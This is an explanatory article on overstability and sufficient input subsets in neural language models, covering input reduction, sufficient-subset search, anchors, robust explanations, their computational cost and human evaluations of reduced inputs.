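# Overstability and sufficient inputs in neural language models

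## What does it mean for a model to ignore most of its input?

Overstability is an error in which a language model keeps its prediction after a change to the text that should have changed the answer. Researchers have also found that a model often makes the same prediction, with similar confidence, when given only a small part of the input, sometimes a single word. They have studied both behaviors since about 2016, first in text classifiers and question-answering systems and later in large language models.

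*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case. Feng and colleagues gave a question-answering model a short paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. It said that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues then removed words from the question one at a time until only "did" remained. The model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

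The example supports a weaker conclusion than "the model never used the question". We need a few definitions to state it.

### Tasks, datasets and confidence

Much of the early research used three tasks. The first is text classification, in which a model assigns one label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a review. The second is entailment, also known as natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction), or doing neither (neutral).

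*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known early entailment dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote a new sentence, the hypothesis, to fit each given label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

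The Tesla example belongs to the third task, span-extraction reading comprehension. The model receives a paragraph and a question, and answers by marking a span, which is an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released *SQuAD*, the dataset behind most of this work, with 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every question in this first version had an answer in the paragraph, so a model trained on it had no way to respond that a question has no answer.

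Confidence here means the probability that a model gives to its prediction. For an input x, a classifier assigns a probability f(y | x) to each possible label y, with the probabilities summing to one, and predicts the label with the highest probability. A span-extraction model does much the same with positions in the paragraph. The model in the Tesla example computes one distribution for the start of the answer and another for the end. A confidence of 0.91 therefore ranks one stretch of the paragraph against the others, but does not measure whether the question made sense. Feng and colleagues argue that confidence is a poor guide to how uncertain the model ought to be.

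### Overstability and brittleness

The cleanest definitions come from research on images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, compare a classifier D with an oracle o, an imagined judge who always knows the correct answer. Let x be an input and x′ an edited version of it. Simplified a little, the two errors are:

- Overstability: the correct answers differ, o(x) ≠ o(x′), but the model's outputs are the same, D(x) = D(x′).
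- Brittleness: the correct answers are the same, o(x) = o(x′), but the model's outputs differ, D(x) ≠ D(x′).

An edit can also make a question unanswerable. The correct response is then "no answer", and a model that still gives its old answer is overstable.

Both definitions concern a pair of inputs, and in each case at most one of the two outputs can be right. Neither definition specifies which one. If the model was right about the original text, an overstable prediction on the edited text must be wrong.

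In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) used the same distinction to create two sets of edits for testing dialogue systems, "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". The four cells below contain their sentence pairs.

| | The edit preserves the meaning | The edit changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **The output stays the same** | Right: "She bought a bike" → "She purchased a bicycle" | Overstable: "I want some coffee" → "I don't want some coffee" |
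| **The output changes** | Brittle: "How old are you" → "What's your age" | Right to change: "You need to install Ubuntu" → "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" |

An assistant that responds to both coffee sentences by promising to bring coffee has missed the negation. In the bottom-right cell, the output must change, but that isn't enough, since the new reply can still be bad.

Stability is desirable under the edits in the left column but a fault under those in the right one, so interpreting how often a model kept its answer requires knowing which column the edits belong to. Sometimes this is hard to settle. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, deleted more and more words from 50 programming problems and gave the remaining text to three language models of the time. In 85% of cases the models still wrote code that passed the original problem's tests. The paper describes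 this as over-robustness in one place and correct tolerance of noise in another, and both descriptions are defensible. Ismailov and Asanova had left the function's descriptive name in place, and the pass rate dropped when they replaced it with a neutral one, so the name had evidently supplied part of the missing task.

The right column is easier to judge when the edit clearly reverses the meaning. Ismailov and Asanova also swapped decisive words, such as "max" for "min", and counted a failure on the original tests as a reaction to the edit. Only 54% of the programs failed. This figure probably overstates how often the models reacted, because they failed 8 to 15% of the problems before any edit.

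A single accuracy score can hide either error. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding meaningless pseudo-words to the prompt usually left the average score of recent models almost unchanged, because some answers got worse while others got better. A measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests for both errors. It uses six families of edits that preserve the answer to a mathematics problem, including paraphrase and irrelevant context, and a seventh that makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse.

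All of this assumes that there is a correct answer for the oracle to know. Usually there is, but readers can disagree about what a sentence means. When Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of the SNLI pairs checked, at least three of five annotators agreed on the label in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. An edit that changes the label from "contradiction" to "neutral" for one reader may not change it for another.

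### Sufficient subsets

The Tesla example involves a different idea, which one can state without any reference to correct answers. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as follows. Choose a threshold τ, for instance 0.9, and let f(x) be the model's probability for the label in question. Let x_S be the input with every word outside the subset S masked, that is, replaced by a neutral stand-in that carries no information. The subset S is sufficient if

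f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Carter and colleagues also require S to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of S reaches the threshold. Without that condition, the whole text would count as a sufficient subset.

Feng and colleagues used a similar idea, but they deleted words instead of masking them and required only that the prediction stay the same. Strictly speaking, the sufficient subset in the Tesla example is the word "did" together with the entire paragraph, which they left untouched and which already contained the answer.

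### Sufficient, ignored, unwarranted

Discussions of such examples often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a few words suffice for the model's prediction, that the model ignores the other words, and that the prediction is unwarranted.

Running a model on a few words alone can show that they suffice for its answer. The model should also be run on an empty input, because if the answer stays the same, those words weren't responsible for it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a network that answers questions about images. The network kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from all the questions, but it kept 44.3% even when the questions were empty. Most of the remaining accuracy came from the image and the network's tendency to favor certain answers, and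 "color" added little. The model in the Tesla example should likewise be tested with a blank question.

Sufficiency does not establish that the model ignores the other words, which is a much stronger claim. A simple classifier might score each word of a restaurant review, add the scores and use the logistic function to turn the sum into a probability that the review is positive. Suppose "delicious" scores +3, "slow" scores −1 and every other word scores 0. A review with both words has a sum of 2, so the classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.88. On "delicious" alone, the sum is 3 and the confidence is 0.95, so that word is sufficient at a threshold of 0.85. But the classifier did not ignore "slow", which lowered its confidence by seven percentage points.

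The Tesla example follows the same pattern. Deleting words raised the confidence from 0.78 to 0.91, so those words must have affected the output, but they did not determine which span ranked first. A text can also contain several sufficient subsets with no word in common. Carter and colleagues show a beer review in which three separate groups of words are each enough for the model to predict that the reviewer liked the aroma. It would be odd to say that the model uses any one of these groups and ignores the rest.

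Testing whether a model ignores a word requires changing only that word, preferably to one that alters the correct answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues showed a network a photograph of a building and asked, "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very", but it gave the same answer when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". In a larger test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "copyrights" or "tweet". On average, the network kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This is direct evidence of overstability, at least for the substitutes they tried.

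A model's probabilities can change even when its answer does not, so a stricter definition of ignoring part of the input requires the whole output to stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images with visibly different content for which a network returned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 of its classes.

Whether a prediction is unwarranted depends on what the remaining words support. Judging this requires a standard outside the model, and Feng and colleagues used human readers. The readers answered 200 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly. Their F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, was 80.6 out of 100 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. If human judgement is the standard, most of the reduced questions did not justify a confident answer.

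A second standard is whether the remaining input predicts the label within the dataset, and this can disagree with human judgment. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reduced small photographs to the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a classifier. People could not make out what the pictures showed, but new classifiers trained only on these scattered pixels sorted equally reduced test images with little loss of accuracy. The pixels were therefore real evidence within that dataset, though a prediction based on them can still be unwarranted as an account of what is in the picture. However, a trained model had picked the pixels, so the selection itself may have passed on some of what that model had learned. The paper calls confident predictions from such pixels "overinterpretation".

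### Where the terms come from

Mudrakarta and colleagues credit Agrawal and colleagues with noticing in 2016 that systems for answering questions about images often settle on an answer after a small fragment of the question. The term "overstability" came a year later, in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Most research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, then dealt with image classifiers that changed their label after an imperceptible change to the picture. Jia and Liang pointed to the opposite weakness in reading. They compared the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The two share most of their words but make different claims, and Jia and Liang call a model that treats them as equivalent overly stable.

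Jia and Liang's usage does not quite match the definition by pairs of outputs. Their experiment added a misleading sentence to the paragraph without changing the correct answer, so a model that was misled by it *changed* its output, which is brittleness if judged by outputs alone. They called it overstability because of the presumed cause, a failure to distinguish the sentence that answers the question from a similar one that does not.

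Mudrakarta and colleagues extended the term "overstability" from paragraphs to questions, and from reading comprehension to questions about images and tables. Their "overstability test" measures how much accuracy remains as words are removed from the questions. This brought overstability closer to sufficiency, which is one reason later papers do not always separate the two. Other terms are also in use. Jacobsen and colleagues write of excessive invariance, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) applies the term "invariance-based" to adversarial examples that change the correct label but not the model's prediction.

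In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) prefer the term "undersensitivity" and call brittleness "oversensitivity". They also object to using fragments as evidence, because it is unclear how a model should behave on text that no person would write. They looked instead for altered questions that read naturally but have no answer in the paragraph. Their model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so it could give no answer. In their opening example, it correctly answered a question about the renaming of Fort Caroline with 98% confidence, and gave the same answer to an unanswerable variant with 99% confidence.

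## How are the words that suffice for a prediction found?

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, over a million for a sentence of twenty words, so trying them all is rarely practical. Researchers instead use search methods, which differ in the order they test words and in what they replace removed words with. Both choices affect the result.

One small example can serve for all of them. Take the review "a dull plot but superb acting" and a classifier that adds up word scores, like the one for restaurant reviews above but with a constant term. Its sum is

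−0.5 + 3 (superb) + 1.5 (acting) − 1 (dull),

and every other word scores 0. For the full text the sum is 3 and the probability of "positive" is 0.95. For an empty text the sum is −0.5 and the probability 0.38, so with no words at all the classifier predicts "negative".

### Leave-one-out importance

The simplest method removes one word, records how far the confidence falls, puts the word back and goes on to the next. Feng and colleagues write the importance of word x_i as

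g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where y is the label that the model originally predicted and x₋ᵢ is the text without that word. In the review, "superb" has an importance of 0.453, "acting" 0.135 and "dull" −0.029. The negative value means that the confidence rises when "dull" goes.

A text of n words requires n further runs of the model, which is slow for long texts, so Feng and colleagues used an approximation. A neural network receives each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. A backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the output would change with each of those numbers. The dot product of a word's embedding with its gradient approximates the word's importance, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the importance of every word. Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation.

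The approximation ranks words better than it estimates the size of their effects. If we treat the scores in the review as one-number embeddings, it gives 0.136 for "superb", 0.068 for "acting" and −0.045 for "dull". The order is right, but the value for "superb" is less than a third of the true drop. This is because a gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at a sum of 3 but gets steeper as the sum falls.

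Leave-one-out also has a more basic limitation, even when computed exactly, because it measures only the effect of removing one word from the full text. If two words carry the same evidence, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. The ranking can also change abruptly as the text gets shorter. In a question Feng and colleagues examined, about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important after they removed the single lowest-ranked word. Sorting the words once and keeping the top few is therefore an unreliable way to find a sufficient subset.

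### Input reduction

Input reduction deals with this by recalculating the importance after every removal:

1. Compute the importance of each remaining word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest importance.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the prediction is the same, return to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

In the review, the procedure removes "dull" first, and the confidence rises to 0.98. Removing "a", "plot" and "but" next does not lower the confidence. Of the remaining two words, "acting" matters less, and removing it lowers the confidence to 0.92. Removing "superb" as well would change the label, so the procedure stops with only "superb" left.

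Feng and colleagues print the full sequence of word removals for a reading-comprehension question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The paragraph said where each of the two teams had practiced. The first word removed was "Broncos", after which a reader could not tell which team was meant. The model still gave the Broncos' practice site, and its confidence barely changed, going from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. Further removals led to "Where did practice Super?", with confidences of 0.93 and 0.90, and then to "did practice Super?", with 0.40 and 0.50. The procedure accepted this last step because the answer had not changed, even though confidence had fallen by about half. A reduced input is therefore sufficient to produce the same prediction, but not always with the same confidence.

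Always removing the least important word can also miss a shorter result, because an early removal may rule out better ones later. Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions of the text and may remove any of the k least important words at each step. They set k to five because larger values gave similar results but took more computation. For short inputs, they lowered it to max(1, min(k, L − 3)), where L is the current number of words, so an input of eight or more words has five candidates for removal and an input of six words has three. The beam search often left only one or two words. They said they wanted to find the shortest inputs, "potentially the most meaningless", so the results show how far a text can be reduced in extreme cases.

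### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction produces one short text per search path and has no confidence threshold. Carter and colleagues instead look for several sufficient input subsets that share no words. As in the definition given earlier, each subset must reach the threshold τ on its own, and no smaller part of it may do so. They also require the model's confidence to fall below τ when all the subsets are masked together.

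Three procedures build the collection. *BackSelect* starts from the whole text and repeatedly masks the word whose removal leaves the model's output highest, recording the order until every word is masked. *FindSIS* then restores the words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold τ. The restored words are one sufficient subset. *SIScollection* masks this subset and repeats the other two procedures on the remaining words, stopping once the model's output on those words falls below τ.

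With τ = 0.8, BackSelect takes the example review through these stages:

| Unmasked words | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a dull plot but superb acting | 0.95 |
| a plot but superb acting | 0.98 |
| superb acting | 0.98 |
| superb | 0.92 |
| none | 0.38 |

FindSIS restores "superb", and the probability reaches 0.92, which meets the threshold. SIScollection then masks "superb" in the full review. The sum drops to 0 and the probability to 0.50, which is below the threshold, so the search ends with one subset containing only "superb".

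As in the restaurant review, removing the evidence against the prediction raised confidence, so a rise during a reduction is not by itself a sign of a malfunction. One word also sufficed, although the classifier uses three. "Acting" still matters, however. At a threshold of 0.9, "superb" alone passes with a probability of 0.92, but masking only "acting" in the full review lowers the probability to 0.82, which is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, "superb" no longer suffices and the subset becomes "superb acting".

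Carter and colleagues prove that their search meets all three criteria exactly for additive models of this kind. They also show that, in such models, a sufficient subset never contains a word that counted against the prediction. A reader who saw only the subset would not learn that the review called the plot dull, or that this counted against the prediction.

#### Cost and direction of the search

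For a text of p words, choosing the first word to mask takes p runs of the model, choosing the next takes p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. That is 21 runs for the six-word review, about 20,000 for a 200-word review and about 500,000 for a 1,000-word text. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k runs. The candidates within a step are independent, so a computer that can process them all as one batch needs only on the order of pk batches.

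One could also search forward, starting from a fully masked text and adding the most helpful word each time. Carter and colleagues searched backward because words interact. In "the film is not bad", for example, "not" and "bad" may each push a classifier toward "negative" on their own, so a forward search for the words that support a "positive" prediction may pick neither. A backward search starts with both words in place and detects the drop in confidence when it masks one of them.

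The search also has to continue until every word is masked, because the output can fall below the threshold and later rise above it again. In one example, a network classified an image of a handwritten 9, and the threshold was 0.7. Stopping when the output first fell below the threshold would have produced a large set of pixels with a probability of 0.700, whereas the complete search found a smaller set with a probability of 0.704.

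#### What the search guarantees

For models in general, the search meets the criteria only approximately. But Carter and colleagues prove that no single word can be dropped from a subset it returns without the model's output falling below τ (their Proposition 1). When BackSelect reached that subset, it masked the word whose loss lowered the output least, and the output still fell below τ. Masking any other word would have lowered it at least as much.

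Dropping two words at once might still work. Suppose three words u, v and w together give an output of 0.90, and the threshold is 0.8. The pair u and v gives 0.70, u and w gives 0.60, and v and w gives 0.50. The word w alone gives 0.85, and u or v alone gives 0.30. BackSelect masks w first, since that leaves the highest output, and never tests w by itself. It returns all three words, although w alone would have been enough. *VeriX* (2022), a method for image classifiers, makes a similar distinction between a locally minimal explanation and the smallest one overall. The size of a subset found by a search like this is therefore only an upper limit on how many words the model needs.

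By Proposition 2, masking the whole collection brings the output below the threshold, unless the collection covers the entire text. The evidence for the decision must therefore involve words in the collection. However, the collection may not list every sufficient subset. If a text contains three equally strong words and any two of them suffice, the search returns one pair and stops because the remaining word is too weak on its own, so it misses the other two pairs. The method returns nothing if the fully masked text already reaches the threshold, which excludes predictions that the model would make by default.

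In experiments on beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared the backward search with three methods that rank the words only once: leave-one-out with masking; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the input. When each method could keep only as many words as the backward search had kept, the prediction from those words often fell far short of the threshold. The methods needed considerably more words to reach it.

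A sufficient subset is also specific to one model. Carter and colleagues trained two networks with different designs that performed about equally well on the reviews, and the words that sufficed for one typically did not suffice for the other. One needed only "delicious" or "very nice" to predict a good aroma, while the other relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". Sentences that a human annotator had marked as describing the aroma often did not preserve the prediction.

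### What takes the place of the missing words

Whether a subset of words suffices depends on how the other words are removed or replaced. In the additive classifier, deleting a word has the same effect as masking it, because both remove its score. In most neural networks, deleting and masking give different results.

Deletion shortens the text and joins words that were apart. The model then processes an ungrammatical string, and part of any change in its output may come from the lost word order. Masking keeps every word in its position but needs a stand-in that carries no information, which few models provide. Carter and colleagues used the average of all word embeddings and found that random values drawn from the data had roughly the same effect on predictions. Setting the input to zero had a larger effect, so zero was apparently not neutral for these networks. An average embedding is not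 a real word, so masked texts are also unlike anything the model was trained on.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, filled the gaps with other words instead. An anchor is a rule such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'". To test it, their program keeps those words and replaces others at random with words of the same part of speech, favoring replacements with similar embeddings. This produces many variants z of the original text x. The rule's precision is the share of variants on which the model makes the same prediction as on x:

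prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | the rule A applies to z).

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the program picks the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of random variants the rule applies to.

The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds words, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage so that it does not depend on a single early choice. The program estimates each candidate's precision from sampled variants, drawing more only for candidates that are still hard to tell apart. A candidate passes once the samples give 95% confidence that its true precision is above the threshold.

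In one of their examples, a system that answers questions about images was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" and answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a question about a toenail in a flowchart. These answers are direct evidence of overstability because the variants were new questions rather than fragments of the original, and some had no sensible answer.

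Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors helped 26 machine learning students predict a model's behavior. For questions about two images, students who had seen one anchor were right in 93% and 99% of the predictions they chose to make, compared with 62% and 68% without any explanation. After seeing an anchor, they made predictions for only about 30% of the questions, because an anchor provides no information about texts to which it does not apply. Anchors also become long when the model is nearly undecided. When a model gave a probability of 0.57 that one person's income was above $50,000, the anchor contained nine of the twelve available facts.

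*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) defines this probabilistic kind of sufficiency in general form. A subset S is sufficient if the model keeps its label with probability at least δ when S stays fixed and the other inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution. The choice of distribution matters as much as δ, because a subset that suffices when the replacements are close synonyms may fail when they can be any noun.

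A stricter definition allows no exceptions. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, call a subset E a robust explanation if the model M keeps its label for every allowed replacement of the other words:

M(x′) = M(x) for all x′ ∈ B_E(t),

where B_E(t) contains every variant of the text t that leaves E unchanged and alters the other words within set limits.

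To see how these definitions differ, suppose the classifier in the review example also knows the word "dreadful", with a score of −5. "A dreadful plot but superb acting" then has a sum of −1 and a probability of only 0.27. Whether "superb" suffices for the original prediction now depends on the definition:

| Method | What happens to the other words | What must hold | Is "superb" sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
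| Input reduction | Deleted | The label stays the same | Yes |
| Sufficient input subset | Masked | The probability is at least τ | Yes at 0.8, no at 0.95 |
| Anchor | Replaced at random | The label stays the same in at least 95% of cases | Only if words like "dreadful" are rare among the replacements |
| Robust explanation | Replaced in every allowed way | The label never changes | No, if "dreadful" is an allowed replacement for "dull" |

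A claim that one word suffices for a prediction is much weaker if the other words were deleted or masked than if they were replaced. Replacement is a stricter test because the word must preserve the prediction despite any contrary evidence from the new words, not just in the absence of other evidence.

### Necessity

The opposite approach is to look for words whose removal loses the prediction, which the literature calls necessary, or contrastive. A word can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the review is changed to "a wonderful plot and superb acting" and "wonderful" scores 3, the same as "superb". Each of the two words gives 0.92 on its own, so each is sufficient at a threshold of 0.8. Neither is necessary, because masking one of them leaves a probability of 0.98. Masking both loses the prediction, since only "acting" remains and the probability falls to 0.73.

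In this example, the necessary set contains one word from each sufficient subset. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes an earlier proof of a similar result for models that can be written in formal logic. In these models, a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction must include at least one word from every sufficient subset. This is because the prediction stays the same as long as all the words in a sufficient subset do, whatever the other words are.

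Masking gives no such guarantee. In the original review, "superb" is sufficient at a threshold of 0.9, yet masking "acting" brings the prediction below that threshold even though "superb" remains, because "dull" also remains and the total is too low without "acting" to offset it. Sufficiency under masking means only that "superb" is enough when every other word is masked, so it may not be enough when some of them are still present.

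*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* defines both ideas numerically, without a threshold for the label. It fixes the words in a set S, draws the others at random, and averages the model's output. S is sufficient if this average is within ε of the output for the full text. S is necessary if randomizing the words *in* S brings the average within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when all the words are random. This form of necessity is demanding. Masking "superb" lowers the probability to 0.50, which loses the confident prediction, but the baseline is 0.38 if we use the empty review. With ε = 0.1, "superb" would be sufficient but not necessary.

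The same work proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one word if ε is less than half the distance between the full output and the baseline, and if the sufficient set remains sufficient whichever words are added to it. If the two sets shared no words, randomizing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set unchanged. The output would then have to be close to both the full output and the baseline, which are too far apart for that. "Superb" failed the second condition at the threshold of 0.9, because adding "dull" lowered the output too much.

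A short sufficient subset shows that the model could have made the prediction on little evidence. If the smallest necessary set is large, the text contains many separate pieces of evidence, and removing any one of them would not have changed the prediction.

### Subsets with a guarantee

For each of their robust explanations, La Malfa and colleagues prove that no allowed replacement of the other words changes the label, and that no subset with a lower total penalty has this property. If every word has the same penalty, the explanation is the smallest such subset.

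The proof depends on limiting what can replace the other words. If they could take any value, the only robust explanation would usually be the complete text. Even when La Malfa and colleagues let each embedding in the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" vary by only up to 0.1, the smallest robust explanation was the whole review. In most of their experiments, they instead took the k words with the most similar embeddings and drew the smallest box around them in the embedding space. A replacement could be any point in that box.

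One of their two algorithms builds the smallest subset from failures:

1. Propose a subset, beginning with the empty one.
2. Have a verification program check whether any allowed change to the other words alters the label. If none does, the subset is the answer.
3. Otherwise the program returns a counterexample. At least one of the words that differ in it must belong to every robust explanation, since fixing none of them would permit the same failure.
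4. Propose the smallest subset that contains at least one word from each counterexample so far, and return to step 2.

Every proposal is the smallest subset consistent with the known failures, so the first one to pass is the smallest that suffices. The second algorithm instead looks for the largest group of words that can vary freely without changing the label. It branches over the possible groups and discards any branch that cannot yield a larger group than the largest found so far.

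The same program can show that certain words, such as actors' names in a film review, do not matter. It searches for a robust explanation that excludes them. If one exists, no allowed change to those words alone can alter the label; otherwise, some such change does. La Malfa and colleagues found reviews in which every robust explanation contained a proper name. This test comes closer to showing whether a model ignores a word than any sufficient subset does.

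La Malfa and colleagues also checked how many anchors were robust in this sense, using two types of small network and two sentiment datasets, one of film reviews and one of tweets. The anchors had an average precision between 0.97 and 0.996. With one type of network, 12.5% of the anchors for reviews and 7.5% of those for tweets were robust. With the other, none of the anchors for reviews and 5.4% of those for tweets were robust. A rule can therefore hold in almost every random sample and still have exceptions close to the original text. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because anchors were never meant to hold without exception. The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so some of these exceptions might not occur in real text.

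### The cost of a guarantee

Guarantees took a lot of computation even for small networks and short texts. La Malfa and colleagues used networks with at most 20,000 parameters and texts of at most 100 words. With the tightest limits on the replacements, their two algorithms took an average of 8 and 64 seconds per text. With limits ten times as wide, they took about 42 and 59 minutes. Running times varied greatly between texts. On one tweet, the second algorithm finished in under half a second, while the first reached the two-hour time limit.

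Theory explains part of this. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) compares how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient subset under different definitions, for networks built from a common type of unit:

- If fixed stand-ins replace the missing words, as in masking, the problem is NP-complete. One run of the model can check a proposed subset, but no known method finds the smallest one efficiently in all cases.
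- If the subset must hold for every replacement, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder. Even checking one proposal means searching through all the replacements.
- If the subset must hold with a given probability, the problem is NP^PP-hard, because checking a proposal amounts to counting the replacements that preserve the label.

Finding a subset close to the smallest is also hard in the worst case. For masking, the same work proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee a size within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum for any ε > 0, where n is the number of input features. For small ε, that guarantee would be barely better than returning the entire input, which is always within a factor of n. The result concerns the hardest possible networks, and a greedy search may do far better on an ordinary one, but its output doesn't show how close it came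 to the minimum.

According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction is easier than finding the smallest sufficient subset. For decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests, the first problem can be solved efficiently, but the second is NP-hard. For neural networks, the first is NP-hard and the second is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The survey in the same paper also covers the weaker aim of finding a subset from which nothing more can be dropped. For decision trees, such a subset can be found efficiently if the prediction must hold for every replacement of the other inputs, but finding one is NP-hard if the prediction must hold with a given probability. This is probably because, under the strict definition, fixing one more word leaves fewer possible replacements, so a robust subset stays robust and one can safely drop words one at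 a time. Under the probabilistic definition, fixing one more word can make the prediction less likely to hold if that word is evidence against it. Masking has the same problem, as the example with u, v and w showed.

Some researchers avoid the search by training a model to identify its own sufficient inputs. Bassan and colleagues did this for networks that predict the next event in business records such as loan applications. Their network produced a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input value. During training, they kept the inputs that scored at least 0.5, replaced the others with random values and ran the network again. They penalized the network for changing its prediction and for keeping too many inputs. These subsets were sufficient more often than anchors were, and took much less time to compute. But the method requires training the network to produce the subsets, so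 it cannot identify which words sufficed for a model that already exists.

Another way to shorten the search, used for large language models, is to consider fewer subsets. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) tests only unbroken stretches at the end of a text. Its "minimal context length" is the smallest number of final tokens (words or pieces of words) from which the model correctly predicts the next token with a chosen level of confidence. A text of n tokens has only n of these stretches, so the search takes little computation even for long inputs. But the measure can greatly overstate how much text the prediction requires. If the prediction depends on a name 300 tokens back, the minimal context length is at least 300, even if the name and a few recent words would have been enough.

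## How much of a text can be removed before the prediction changes?

How much of a text can be removed depends heavily on how one chooses the words to delete. A search that chooses deletions separately for each text, and checks the prediction after each one, can often remove well over half of the text and sometimes all but one or two words. A fixed rule, such as deleting every preposition, usually lowers accuracy after removing far fewer words.

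A high share of removed words also has two possible explanations. The words may have repeated information in the rest of the text, in which case a careful reader would not need them either. Or the model may have kept its prediction after losing information it needed.

### Down to one or two words

In 2018, Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to three tasks, with one neural network for each. They shortened the question but kept the paragraph in SQuAD, shortened the hypothesis but kept the premise in SNLI, and shortened the question but kept the image in VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. For SQuAD, they counted a prediction as unchanged only if the span was exactly the same.

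The shortest versions found averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD questions, 2.30 for VQA questions about images, and 1.50 for SNLI hypotheses. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

For example, the question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" shrank to "Who the defeat the". The paragraph named two teams that the Broncos had beaten in successive rounds, and the remaining words don't indicate which one is meant. In an SNLI example, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The network labeled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with 0.977 confidence, and gave the single word "dancing" the same label with 0.706 confidence. Since the couple in the premise were dancing, the second label is hard to justify however the word is interpreted.

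Feng and colleagues ran fifty reduced SNLI examples for each label through a second network with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the first in 81.3% of cases. This is far above the roughly one third expected by chance, which suggests that the two networks had learned some of the same associations. Carter and colleagues had found little transfer of this kind between their two networks for beer reviews, but their test was stricter because the fragments had to reach a confidence threshold in the second network, rather than just lead it to pick the same one of three labels.

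### What human readers could still answer

To test whether the fragments justified the predictions, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the networks had classified correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered the original examples and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original text with two fragments of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose the fragment they preferred.

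| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Chose the reduced text over a random fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |

Scores fell steeply for reading comprehension and entailment, but only by about 16 points for contradiction and hardly at all for neutral pairs. Feng and colleagues concluded that the reduced examples lacked the information to support any label, but the uneven fall does not quite fit that conclusion.

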